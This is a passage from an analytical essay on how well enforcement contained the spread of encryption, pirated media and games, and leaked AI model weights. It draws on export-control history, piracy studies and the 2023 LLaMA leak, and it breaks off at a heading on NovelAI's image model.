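The dates do not fit the popular account very well. The government loosened the rules in 1996 and again in 1998, before any appeals court had ruled against it, and the Junger decision came three months after the January 2000 rules. The Bernstein decision fits better, since the administration announced its retreat four months later. Diffie and Landau agree that officials feared a Supreme Court ruling against controls on source code. The new regulations were also lenient toward public source code, as one would expect if the government wanted to end the lawsuits.

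Diffie and Landau put more weight on business and politics. The internet had created a large demand for encryption, and American companies feared losing that business to foreign competitors. In Congress, the SAFE bill, which would have loosened the controls, had cleared five House committees when the administration announced its own changes. By acting first, the administration avoided a law that would have reduced its discretion. Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement, was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley.

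By the end, 258 House members had sponsored the bill, but the House Armed Services and Intelligence committees had rewritten it to give the president sole authority over encryption exports, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House would have had to choose between conflicting versions, and the administration opposed the original. Congress might well have passed nothing, though the number of sponsors must have worried the White House.

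European governments were also moving away from the American position. In December 1998 the United States had persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only if its keys were no longer than 64 bits. Then a report for the European Parliament drew attention to ECHELON, an American-led system for intercepting communications, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. In June 2000 the EU announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and close trading partners. The United States adopted similar terms the next month.

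Open-source software made enforcement harder. The controls were designed for an identifiable company selling a finished product, but groups of volunteers in several countries were writing programs together. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, programmers abroad could add it. The US military also wanted to buy cheap commercial software with good security, but manufacturers had little reason to make it while they could not export it.

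Diffie and Landau note in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the NSA approved both the January and July 2000 rules, although officials could foresee that these would leave more traffic unreadable. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him.

On this evidence, the lawsuits were one of several pressures, and they probably mattered most for source code. Commercial and political pressure explains more of the change in the rules for ordinary products, which no appeals court had ordered the government to release from export controls.

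### Did foreign products make the controls pointless?

Industry's main argument against the controls was that encryption products were available from foreign suppliers. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) tried to count these products. They started from a database that a security company had kept since 1993, sent requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, and searched trade magazines and the web.

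Hoffman and colleagues found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms they considered strong, with keys typically longer than 56 bits. They had found the 149 additions in three weeks, so more probably existed. They had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged them, on average, as good as American ones.

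Foreign companies used the American rules in their advertising. An Estonian company promised no "political" limits on its key lengths. Baltimore Technologies, based in London, sold software that added 128-bit encryption to the weakened browsers that American companies exported. An advisory committee to the US government described the rise of Brokat, a German firm that had won half of the European internet banking market. Brokat had entered the business by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers.

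Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, provided some of the survey's funding, and two of the five researchers worked for an American security company. These ties do not make the count wrong, but a count of products does not measure sales or use, since a popular browser and an obscure Estonian email tool would each count once. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets, and that foreign products labelled as strong were sometimes weaker than claimed, which customers could not easily detect.

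*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise seventeen years later. By then the dispute was about backdoors, hidden ways for police to read encrypted messages. Schneier, who had written the textbook in Karn's case, asked readers of his blog and newsletter to submit products and received about 600 entries. The researchers added more from Wikipedia lists, app stores and the software-sharing site GitHub.

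Schneier and colleagues identified 865 encryption products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source. Germany had the most of any foreign country, with 112. The researchers saw no difference in quality between American and foreign products, though they relied largely on marketing materials. They called their total a lower bound and said they could easily have found dozens more.

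The number of foreign products fell from 805 to 546, but this does not mean encryption became harder to get. Schneier and colleagues think people needed fewer separate products because they could now download one from anywhere. Very few of the 1999 products were still on the list, but projects could survive the loss of their original developers. When the anonymous makers of TrueCrypt, a free disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, at least three successors based in different countries carried on from its code.

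Schneier and colleagues went further and wrote that the 1999 survey had shown export restrictions "did nothing" to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. Neither survey can support that, because nobody knows how many foreign products would have existed without the restrictions. The controls may even have increased the number, as Brokat's success suggests. The surveys do show that a buyer willing to look could find encryption in many places.

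The Export Administration Act, which governed civilian goods, had provisions for considering whether comparable products were available abroad when deciding on licences and controls. President Clinton exempted encryption from these provisions when he moved it to the Commerce Department in November 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) quotes his order, in which he declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that courts could not review the facts about those products without exposing classified information. The Commerce Department could still consider foreign availability, but an exporter could not force it to loosen a control on that ground. Foreign competition had little legal force after the order, so it helped to end the controls through politics.

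The bureau claimed in the same report that the controls could be very effective, because only a few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption and most of them shared American security concerns. Hoffman and colleagues' list of 35 countries, which included Russia and Iran, makes that doubtful, although they did not say which countries' products were highly sophisticated.

The bureau's licensing figures do not show how much the controls affected trade either. In the 1999 fiscal year it processed 1,749 applications for encryption exports, approved 1,517 worth about $3.7 billion and denied only 20. But companies had little reason to apply when they expected a refusal, and many had already weakened their products to make them easier to export.

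### Weak encryption by default

In the late 1990s anyone with an internet connection and some patience could download strong encryption, but most of the people the controls affected used whatever came with their browser or email program. Outside the United States, the standard versions of Internet Explorer and Netscape Navigator used only 40-bit keys. Users could buy an add-on like Baltimore's, but they had to know they needed it.

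Opponents of the export controls acknowledged that the controls held back the spread of encryption. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a civil-liberties survey of encryption laws worldwide, called them "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption." Diffie and Landau judged that the policy of preventing widespread use of encryption had succeeded for forty of its fifty years. In 2000, encryption still protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications.

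Export controls were only one reason default encryption was slow to arrive. Diffie and Landau also blame the technical difficulty of adding encryption to communication systems, and a marketing problem. Secure systems cost a lot to build at the start, but most of their benefit is lost unless nearly everyone uses them. PGP had the same problem, since a message encrypted with it is useless to a recipient who doesn't have the program. Without the controls, default encryption would probably have arrived earlier, but nobody has measured how much earlier.

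Whether this delay counts as success depends on what the controls were for. The Commerce Department justified them partly as a way to keep encryption from terrorists and drug smugglers. These groups had a strong reason to look for PGP or a foreign product, and the controls could do little to stop them. Schneier and colleagues likewise expect backdoors to catch only criminals who are too careless or lazy to switch products. An agency that collects messages in bulk, however, did benefit from millions of ordinary people sending theirs with weak encryption or none.

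### Export-grade keys in 2015

In the 1990s, software makers had to let American web servers and browsers communicate with exported ones, so they included weak "export-grade" options with deliberately short keys. Many programs still had these options long after the law stopped requiring them, although hardly anyone needed them after 2000.

In 2015 researchers announced two attacks that used these leftovers, FREAK in March and Logjam in May. In both, an attacker who could interfere with a connection tricked the two computers into using a 512-bit public key, the old export limit, even though both could have used a stronger one. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys to give the same protection, so the attacker could break the 512-bit key and then read or alter the traffic. The two attacks targeted different methods of agreeing on a key. Software makers released updates that disabled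 or rejected the weak options.

The risk therefore fell on people in every country, including Americans, whose encryption the rules were never meant to weaken. Officials could repeal an export limit in a day, but the weakened code remained until programmers found and removed it, which in this case took fifteen years.

### Files for printing a gun

The United States tried to apply its export law to posted files again in 2013. That May, Defense Distributed, a Texas group, published files for 3D-printing a mostly plastic pistol called the Liberator. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down because posting them might amount to exporting weapons data without a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and others reposted them on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay. Defense Distributed sued in 2015 on free-speech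 grounds, as Bernstein had, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rule while the case continued. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states objected and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change. In 2020 most such files moved to the Commerce Department's rules, which is why the published exclusion now has an exception for gun files. For much of this time the controls kept Defense Distributed from openly offering the files on its website, but people could still get them elsewhere.

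## What did enforcement against software and media piracy achieve?

The effects of copyright enforcement are easier to measure than those of encryption export controls, because economists can count sales and website visits before and after a court order. Export officials never had a good way to measure how many people their rules kept from using strong encryption. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) reports that most economic studies find that piracy reduces sales of music and films. Copyright owners therefore had good reason to act against the networks that carried the copies.

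### From music servers to BitTorrent

By 1998 people were putting large collections of songs on ordinary web and file servers. Many of these servers belonged to universities, companies and internet providers, which did not want to be sued. Biddle and colleagues write that warning letters and a few court cases drove the collections out of the mainstream shortly after they appeared.

Napster, which started in 1999, left the songs on its users' own computers. Its central index listed which computers had each song, and users copied songs directly from one another. Record companies sued, and in 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that Napster was probably liable because it knew about the copying and could block it. Napster first had to refuse particular searches, such as "Metallica", and then to police the whole network. As songs disappeared from the network, users left and took their own songs with them.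 Napster shut down its service that July.

Gnutella had no central index to shut down, because each user's program passed search requests to a few others, which passed them on. Nobody ran the network, and anyone could write a program for it. But it relied heavily on fast connections at universities and large companies, which could easily disconnect an offending machine. One such connection could carry about as much as a thousand dial-up modems. From 2003 the American record industry also pursued about 35,000 individual sharers over five years.

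The industry then sued companies that distributed file-sharing programs. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that such a company is liable if it encourages infringement, and in 2010 a court order shut down LimeWire, the most popular program for the Gnutella file-sharing network. Within weeks, anonymous programmers released a version that worked without the company.

BitTorrent users find files through ordinary websites, so enforcement targeted those sites next. A Swedish court convicted four men behind The Pirate Bay in 2009, but the site stayed online. In 2012 it began replacing its descriptor files with short links. One user packed links to about 1.6 million torrents into a 90-megabyte file, roughly the size of a music album, so anyone could now copy the index as well as the files.

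| Network | What an operator controlled | What legal action removed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music servers | The files | The servers | Copies on users' computers |
| Napster | The search index | The index | Copies on users' computers |
| Gnutella | Only the popular programs | Some large sharers and program makers | The network's open design and other programs |
| BitTorrent | Websites listing torrents | Some of those sites, often temporarily | Users' files and copies of the lists |

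Biddle and colleagues credit these attacks with much of the innovation in file sharing, since programmers could see that a network with a centre would not last. The lawsuits did, however, close the easiest services, so users had to find and learn the replacements.

### The lock on DVDs

Film studios sold DVDs with a lock called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each licensed player manufacturer received a secret key. Each disc had its own key and carried a copy of it encrypted with each manufacturer's key, so any licensed player could open any disc. If one manufacturer's key leaked, the studios could leave the matching copy off future discs, but the leaked key would still open discs already sold.

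In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a program that removed CSS encryption from any DVD then on sale. He and two anonymous collaborators had used a poorly hidden key from a software player. Withdrawing that key would have achieved little, because CSS keys were only 40 bits long and other programmers soon worked out how to calculate more of them.

The studios sued an American hacker magazine that had posted DeCSS, and won under the DMCA, which bans tools for breaking copy protection. The code still spread through websites and newsgroups, and people printed it on T-shirts. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

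The law worked better against companies. 321 Studios, a Missouri firm, sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops until American courts ordered it to stop in 2004, and it closed that summer. Customers could still download a free copying program, but they had to know it existed and trust whoever had made it.

DVDs were still a huge commercial success, but that does not show that their copy protection, CSS, worked, because films were still slow to download and cheap to rent. Biddle and colleagues observe that CSS was broken soon after ordinary users got the storage and connections to share films. It had lasted until then partly because few people had much use for an unprotected copy.

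### Denuvo and the first twelve weeks

Game publishers use copy protection mainly to delay piracy, because they make most of their sales soon after release. Since 2014 many have used Denuvo, an Austrian product that builds its checks into a game's code. Crackers, who break copy protection, had to find and disable these checks separately in each game, which could take months.

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much this time is worth. According to heise online's *Games*, he studied 86 Denuvo-protected PC games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, comparing the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games that were still uncracked. Neither price nor user ratings explained why some games were cracked sooner than others. This makes the comparison more convincing, because it would have been distorted if crackers had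 always chosen the most popular games first.

A game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less in total than if its Denuvo protection had held, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The loss was about 5% for a crack after six weeks and close to zero after twelve. For a game that would otherwise earn $100 million, delaying the crack from the first week to the sixth would save about $15 million. Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, especially since it can cause technical problems and many players dislike it.

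These figures are less precise than they look. Volckmann had no sales records, so he inferred sales from user reviews and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. If a crack changed how often buyers wrote reviews, that could be mistaken for a change in sales. The overall pattern is still plausible, because free copies can replace few purchases once most buyers have paid.

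In 2026 crackers found a much faster method. They used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, to intercept Denuvo's checks and return false results, so the game ran as if the user had bought it. According to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses*, a free copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within hours of its official release. The same approach worked on many games, so Denuvo now had some of the same weakness as CSS.

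Spider's Web's *Największa zmora graczy pokonana. Ten DRM miał być niepokonany* (2026) reported that, by April, several sources in the piracy world claimed people could play every Denuvo game on PC without paying. Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* mentions a few virtual-reality games that still lacked a proper unlocked version.

Using a hypervisor bypass was riskier than playing an ordinary cracked game. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* explains that players had to turn off most of Windows' low-level security and give a stranger's program complete control of the computer. Some must have decided that the game was not worth the risk. Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, said it was working on a countermeasure.

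Crackers were also removing Denuvo outright. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that in early September a cracker called voices38 released most of a batch of six cracked games within a day. Most of the six were old, and by Volckmann's estimates their publishers had little left to lose. But voices38 had taken only about a month to crack Capcom's new game *Pragmata*, well within the twelve weeks in which a crack matters.

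Denuvo then sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games, as VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported on 18 September. Irdeto also asked a court to help identify voices38, according to Sobiraj's *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (2026). On 28 September, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that DenuvOwO, the group behind the bypasses, had apparently shut down after a member expressed concern about legal action.

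Very few people can remove Denuvo from a new game, so the lawsuit may still delay new cracks if it frightens off two or three of those people. It does nothing about the cracks and bypasses already in circulation, which other programmers can study.

### Blocking one site or fifty-three

A court can order internet providers to block their customers' access to a piracy site, which leaves the site online for everyone else. Customers can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

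Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of website blocking in the United Kingdom. Six internet providers with about 98% of the market blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more piracy sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. A market research company supplied browsing data from a panel of volunteers. For the 2014 round, the data covered 24,620 people over seven months.

The blocks applied to almost everyone in the country at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. If blocking pushes people towards legal services, use of those services should rise more among the heavy users.

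After The Pirate Bay was blocked in 2012, its users went to other torrent sites, and some turned to VPNs. Their visits to paid streaming services did not increase in any lasting way. By contrast, blocking 53 sites cut visits to those sites by 88% and led their users to visit paid services 7% to 12% more than they would have otherwise. A round of blocks in 2013 produced a similar increase of about 8%.

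That increase was small in absolute terms. In the 2014 round, it was 0.16 to 0.25 extra visits per affected person per month, or about one extra film or evening of television every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues estimated that the blocks brought legal services 44,000 to 60,000 more subscribers, about 2% to 3% of Netflix's British growth over the following year.

The researchers think the larger rounds worked because they made piracy less convenient. Most users already know an alternative to any one blocked site, but when dozens are blocked together, people have to find a new site, learn to use it and risk malicious software. Fear of punishment fits the results less well. In 2013 visits fell at unblocked storage sites, which people often reached through links on the blocked sites, but the researchers found no such fall at unblocked torrent sites. Frightened users would probably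 have cut back on both.

The data cover only three months after each round, so users may have found new sites later. The film industry's trade association gave unrestricted funding to the university programme behind the research, although Danaher and colleagues say nobody outside the team controlled the work. Bias seems less likely because they found that the 2012 block failed, which was an unwelcome result for the industry.

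Later research has not settled how much legal use increases. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes a study that found an increase in legal use but mixed effects on unblocked piracy sites. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes another that found only a marginal increase in television viewing.

### Closing kino.to and Megaupload

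On 8 June 2011 German police seized kino.to, a site that linked to films and television programmes, most of them stored elsewhere. It received about 79% of the traffic to Germany's unlicensed video sites. Courts later sent six of its managers to prison for up to four and a half years.

In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) studied the shutdown of kino.to, a video piracy site that was popular in Germany but hardly used in France, Italy or the United Kingdom. They tracked the browsing of 5,000 people in each of the four countries. Compared with people in the other three, Germans cut their visits to piracy sites by only 4.5% after the shutdown. Former kino.to users cut theirs by about 27%, far less than the site's market share would suggest, because many switched to another piracy site. There was little sign that Germans used legal video services more.

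The publicity encouraged some piracy. People who had never visited kino.to but clicked on news about its closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. The increase came mostly from readers of articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. People who clicked on the news may already have been more curious about piracy than others, but that is less likely to explain the whole increase, given its link to particular kinds of article.

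Within six months of the police closing kino.to, its traffic had split about equally among an older rival, a new site called kinoX.to, and 17 smaller sites combined. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, by Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, calls the fall in piracy "significant but short-lived" and suggests that the divided market might resist future action better. To get the same effect again, police would have had to close many sites at once.

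The closure of Megaupload in January 2012 did more for legal sales. Megaupload stored the films itself, along with other material, more than 25 petabytes (25,000 terabytes) in all, so links on many other sites also stopped working when American authorities shut it down. Danaher and colleagues cite one study that found a 6.5% to 8.5% rise in digital revenue from Hollywood films. A second study found that box-office revenue rose for big films but fell for smaller ones, perhaps because pirates had been recommending the smaller films to their friends.

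The owners of other storage sites, who also had something to lose, were frightened too. Within days, Filesonic and Fileserve let users download only files they had uploaded themselves. This made the sites useless for sharing and cut off other people's access to copies that the police had never touched.

The two closures differed in the legal services available at the time, as well as in where the files were stored. Germans in 2011 could not yet subscribe to an unlimited video service like Netflix, which reached Britain only in January 2012. Aguiar and colleagues think that better and cheaper legal services might have persuaded more people to switch from piracy.

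Legal threats against individuals also had mixed results. Danaher and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which music sales rose by 36% after a new law made it easier to take pirates to court. Sales returned to normal after six months, when enforcement had slackened. American lawsuits made people share fewer files, but most of the music remained available.

### Counting unlicensed software

The most familiar figures on software piracy come from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies. It estimated that 37% of the software installed on personal computers worldwide in 2017 was unlicensed, down from 43% in 2013. It put the 2017 rate at 15% in the United States and 66% in China.

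Because the BSA could not count illegal copies directly, its researchers used surveys to estimate the average number of programs on each computer. They multiplied that by the number of computers, subtracted the programs that companies had sold or licensed, and treated the remainder as unlicensed. Small errors in these figures can change the estimated piracy rate substantially. For example, if a country has a million computers with ten programs each, and companies have licensed six million programs, the piracy rate is 40%. If the true average is nine programs, the rate is 33%.

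The BSA also valued the unlicensed software, at $46.3 billion in 2017. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office had reported that experts questioned the BSA's assumption that each illegal copy replaced a sale, and its use of results from surveyed countries to estimate piracy in others. A student who copies a $1,000 program would often have used a cheaper one, or none, if they couldn't copy it. Later BSA reports call the total the "commercial value" of the software rather than a loss.

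The rates are still a useful rough guide. Even after years of lawsuits and technical locks, unlicensed software was common in rich countries and normal in many poorer ones. Enforcement probably explains part of the gap between the United States and China, but incomes and prices also differed, and the BSA's figures cannot separate these causes.

Piracy of films, books and music also remains common. MUSO, a company that sells data on piracy, counted about 216 billion visits to piracy websites in 2024, roughly 6% fewer than in 2023. Not every visit ends in a download, and the count excludes copies people share privately.

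### Why companies buy licences

Biddle and colleagues thought piracy threatened sales to businesses less than sales to consumers, because companies mostly try to stay legal and police their own networks. A company has a known address, money that a court can take and employees who may report it. It would also struggle to hide a program that hundreds of people use every day.

Software companies enforce their licences through audits. A typical business contract lets the vendor check how many copies the customer has installed. If the count exceeds the number of licences, the customer usually has to pay the difference, sometimes with a penalty. An American court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a firm copied wilfully, and the BSA offers rewards to people who report unlicensed software at work. Most managers find it easier to buy the licences than to take that risk.

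It is hard to know how much of this buying audits cause, because no study of them is as strong as the British research on site blocking. Companies also buy software to get updates and technical support, which pirated copies usually lack. But audits do not depend on copy protection, because they give an employer a reason to forbid extra copies even when employees are able to install them.

The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter people who have no assets, use a false name, or live in a country where a foreign vendor is unlikely to win in court. People who use pirated programs alone at home are also seldom audited.

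### Leaving less to copy

Vendors also changed what they sold. In 2013 Adobe, which makes Photoshop, announced that it would sell new versions of its main design programs only by subscription. The programs still ran on customers' computers, and people still cracked them. But a cracked copy could not easily provide the online storage and services that subscribers got from Adobe's servers.

Protection is much stronger when the valuable work happens on the vendor's machines. A customer who uses an online accounting service sees the results but never receives the program that produces them. The same is true of hosted AI models. A pirate would have to break into the vendor's servers or build a substitute. Players of online games have sometimes built substitutes by studying how the official server software behaves and writing their own, but that takes far more work than copying a file.

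Streaming gives films and music much less protection, because the service has to send the customer the whole work. Biddle and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that a video-capture card costing about $100 was enough to record and share pay television. Programmes from streaming services still reach piracy sites.

Streaming offered convenience, and by 2024 it brought in about 69% of the world's recorded-music revenue, according to the industry body IFPI, although most popular songs were still available for free. Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, argue that markets, rather than enforcement, drove down copyright infringement. The British and German results suggest that markets and enforcement can work together, since blocking piracy sites increased legal viewing in Britain, where people could already subscribe to Netflix.

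### Who still got the files

Most of these measures changed what casual users did. Someone who wanted to watch a film that evening might pay a few pounds rather than search for a new site, and a player who couldn't get a game for free at release might buy it. None of the measures stopped people from finding the files if they were willing to keep looking.

Danaher and colleagues' panel included 122 people who had been visiting the blocked sites more than 50 times a month. Their visits to piracy sites of all kinds fell from an average of about 264 a month before the 2014 blocks to about 78 afterwards. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because people chosen for an unusually busy period tend to return to their normal habits. But they still averaged more than two visits a day, so they could still find what they wanted.

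Lost sales are a poor measure when the worry is that one dangerous person will get a file, because someone who would never have bought the file adds nothing to the total, however much harm they could do with it.

A crack that appears after twelve weeks costs a game publisher almost nothing, because most customers have already paid. But someone who wants a file to cause harm may be willing to wait that long. In that case, the delay helps only if other people use it to prepare, or if the file becomes less useful in the meantime.

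The number of dangerous people also matters, just as the number of holders affects the chance of a leak. Suppose each dangerous person has a 50% chance of getting the file, and enforcement cuts that to 5%. If two such people act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 75% to about 10%. With 20 people, it falls from almost 100% to about 64%. The real chances under enforcement would probably be higher, since site blocking and lawsuits work mainly by making people give up, and dangerous people are the least likely to do so.

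## What happened when model weights leaked?

The evidence on leaked model weights comes from a few cases and doesn't include the sales and browsing data that economists had for pirated films. The best documented case is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023.

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described four models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, or individual weights. Meta wanted researchers without much computing power to be able to study such models. It reviewed applications for access case by case, considering academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories anywhere in the world. The licence ruled out commercial use. Meta said these limits were partly meant to prevent misuse.

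Meta gave approved LLaMA applicants a link to download the weights rather than hosted access. It had shared an earlier language model, OPT-175B, with far fewer people, approving 668 of more than 4,500 applicants by July 2022 (Meta, 2022). The New York Times (2023) reported that LLaMA went to 4,000 researchers outside the company, and Meta soon had more than 100,000 requests for access.

### A torrent within a week

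On 3 March 2023, seven days after Meta announced LLaMA, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the models. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* gives the user's name as "llamanon" and dates the post to the evening before. Several torrents were soon available, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Someone asked Meta to add a torrent link to LLaMA's GitHub page, beside the company's application form, suggesting that this would save Meta bandwidth.

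Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described what happened next in an interview he posted online as shawwn. The torrent would have taken him more than 16 hours to download. He found the download link Meta had sent the leaker among the files that had already arrived. The leaker had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and he could download the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. If each parameter took up 16 bits, all four models would total about 236 gigabytes and take about 18 minutes to download at that speed. Presser was trying out LLaMA within half an hour, and he told everyone about the link.

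Meta disabled the download link within two hours. Presser already had the files, so at about two in the morning he began copying them to Cloudflare, whose storage service charged nothing for downloads. Other providers charged for every gigabyte, which could cost someone sharing a popular model thousands of dollars. The copy was ready ninety minutes later, and he changed his download script to use it. More than 140,000 people saw his announcement, and he assumed thousands of them had downloaded the models.

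On 6 March, Meta said it would keep releasing AI tools to approved researchers (Nellis, 2023, *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*). A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy.

### What Meta's notices removed

Meta began sending takedown notices that week. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that GitHub had received one about a user's copy of LLaMA, and the copy was offline by the time the article appeared. The head of Hugging Face warned people not to upload the weights.

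On 20 March, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) about Presser's project. The company claimed that all or most of the project's forks (copies made by other GitHub users) also infringed Meta's copyright. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories (project folders), including Presser's original.

The project contained a script that downloaded LLaMA from elsewhere. Removing 403 copies of the script made the weights harder to get, especially for people who didn't know how to use a torrent. It did not remove the weights from anyone's computer or interrupt the torrents, which had been running for more than two weeks.

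### Who leaked LLaMA?

Presser doubted that the leaker worked for Meta, because the link in the torrent looked like one Meta had generated for an approved applicant. He thought the company could identify that applicant by checking the links it had issued. He was guessing about Meta's records, but the link is still the best public clue to the leaker's identity.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed possible motives for the leak in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, an AI as Normal Technology essay written that month. They wrote that many people in technology consider it unjust for companies to hoard such models, and that many are also angry at being denied access themselves. They thought it less likely that someone had leaked the model just for fun. Since thousands of people had access, they considered it very likely that at least one would want to leak it.

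The leak came sooner than Grimes's estimates for conspiracies would suggest. If 4,000 people each leaked at the highest of his estimated rates, the chance of a leak in any one week would be about 2%. One leak is not enough to establish a rate, and some of the 4,000 may not have had the files by 3 March. But researchers who believe a model should be public have less reason to guard it than the employees Grimes studied had to keep their employers' secrets.

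### From a data centre to a MacBook

Many of the first people to run LLaMA thought it was bad. Presser blamed the code that Meta supplied with the weights, which used poor settings for choosing each next word and did nothing to discourage repetition. After changing the settings, he judged the largest model to be close to GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Lack of skill was an obstacle for a few days, until someone with the right experience fixed the code and shared it.

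People also reduced the computing power LLaMA needed. Presser said a model of this size usually required a server with eight A100s, which are expensive Nvidia data-centre chips. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news summary from that spring, reports that one user got the largest model running on a single A100, which Presser said cost about $2 an hour. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory.

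Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, turned the same version of LLaMA into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, and its users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately, in which case this use did not depend on the leak.

Researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* notes the irony that careful researchers would respect Meta's copyright while people with bad intentions used the leaked files. A university has a reputation and a legal department, so Meta's licence could restrain it much as software audits restrain companies. In April, Microsoft and Peking University released WizardLM, a fine-tuned version of the smallest LLaMA, according to OSAI Index's *WizardLM*.

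On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta (2023) announced a successor, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. It came in a basic version and versions fine-tuned for conversation. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests in the first week. After the release, most people had little reason to look for the leaked files.

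The leak may not have caused this change of policy. In its announcement, Meta pointed to researchers' demand for the first LLaMA and to what they had built with it. The company also had commercial reasons to release models openly. The New York Times describes an internal warning to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that an open-source approach could attract regulators, and that debate appears to have begun before the leak. The leak may have made Meta's application process seem pointless, but Meta might have dropped it anyway.

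### The harms that people predicted

The leak immediately started an argument about misuse. According to The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still could not easily use it, but any malicious person who looked for it could. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that nobody fully knew what such models could do, and that the more widely they circulated, the more likely somebody was to discover a dangerous ability in one.

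Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a machine that wrote lies faster would help propagandists much, because lies were already easy to produce. They also argued that scammers had more trouble finding people who would fall for a scam than writing emails. Slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been freely available for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented malicious use of them outside research. They later added a correction after another researcher challenged a paper they had relied on about Nigerian email scams, but the correction did not affect their other reasons.

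They also proposed a test. If reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent after a few months, people should reconsider how large the risk was. A colleague, Matt Salganik, asked whether malicious users might be harder to catch than students who cheat on homework. They thought that implausible, because software that detects machine-written text works fairly well on large collections, even though it often misjudges individual messages. Relying on this software is the weakest part of the test, because someone would first have to collect the messages and check them.

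Three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about fraud, malware, harassment and other possible harms (U.S. Senate, 2023). Their examples of actual trouble with LLaMA were mild. People had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca's public demonstration, partly because it gave false and troubling answers. The senators also reported that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a message from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money. They found it "easy to imagine" spammers adopting the model, but did not cite any who had.

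This fits the sceptics' expectations better than Ladish's, although a letter from two senators is not a survey. Neither the letter nor the essay gave figures for spam or fraud before and after the leak. The senators asked Meta for any records of misuse and for the number of researchers it had approved.

Later evidence could not easily settle the argument either. From July 2023 a scammer could legally download Llama 2, so harm done with a Meta model after that date would usually be weak evidence of the leak's effects. The research that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed in early 2024 was still too limited to help.

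### NovelAI's image model

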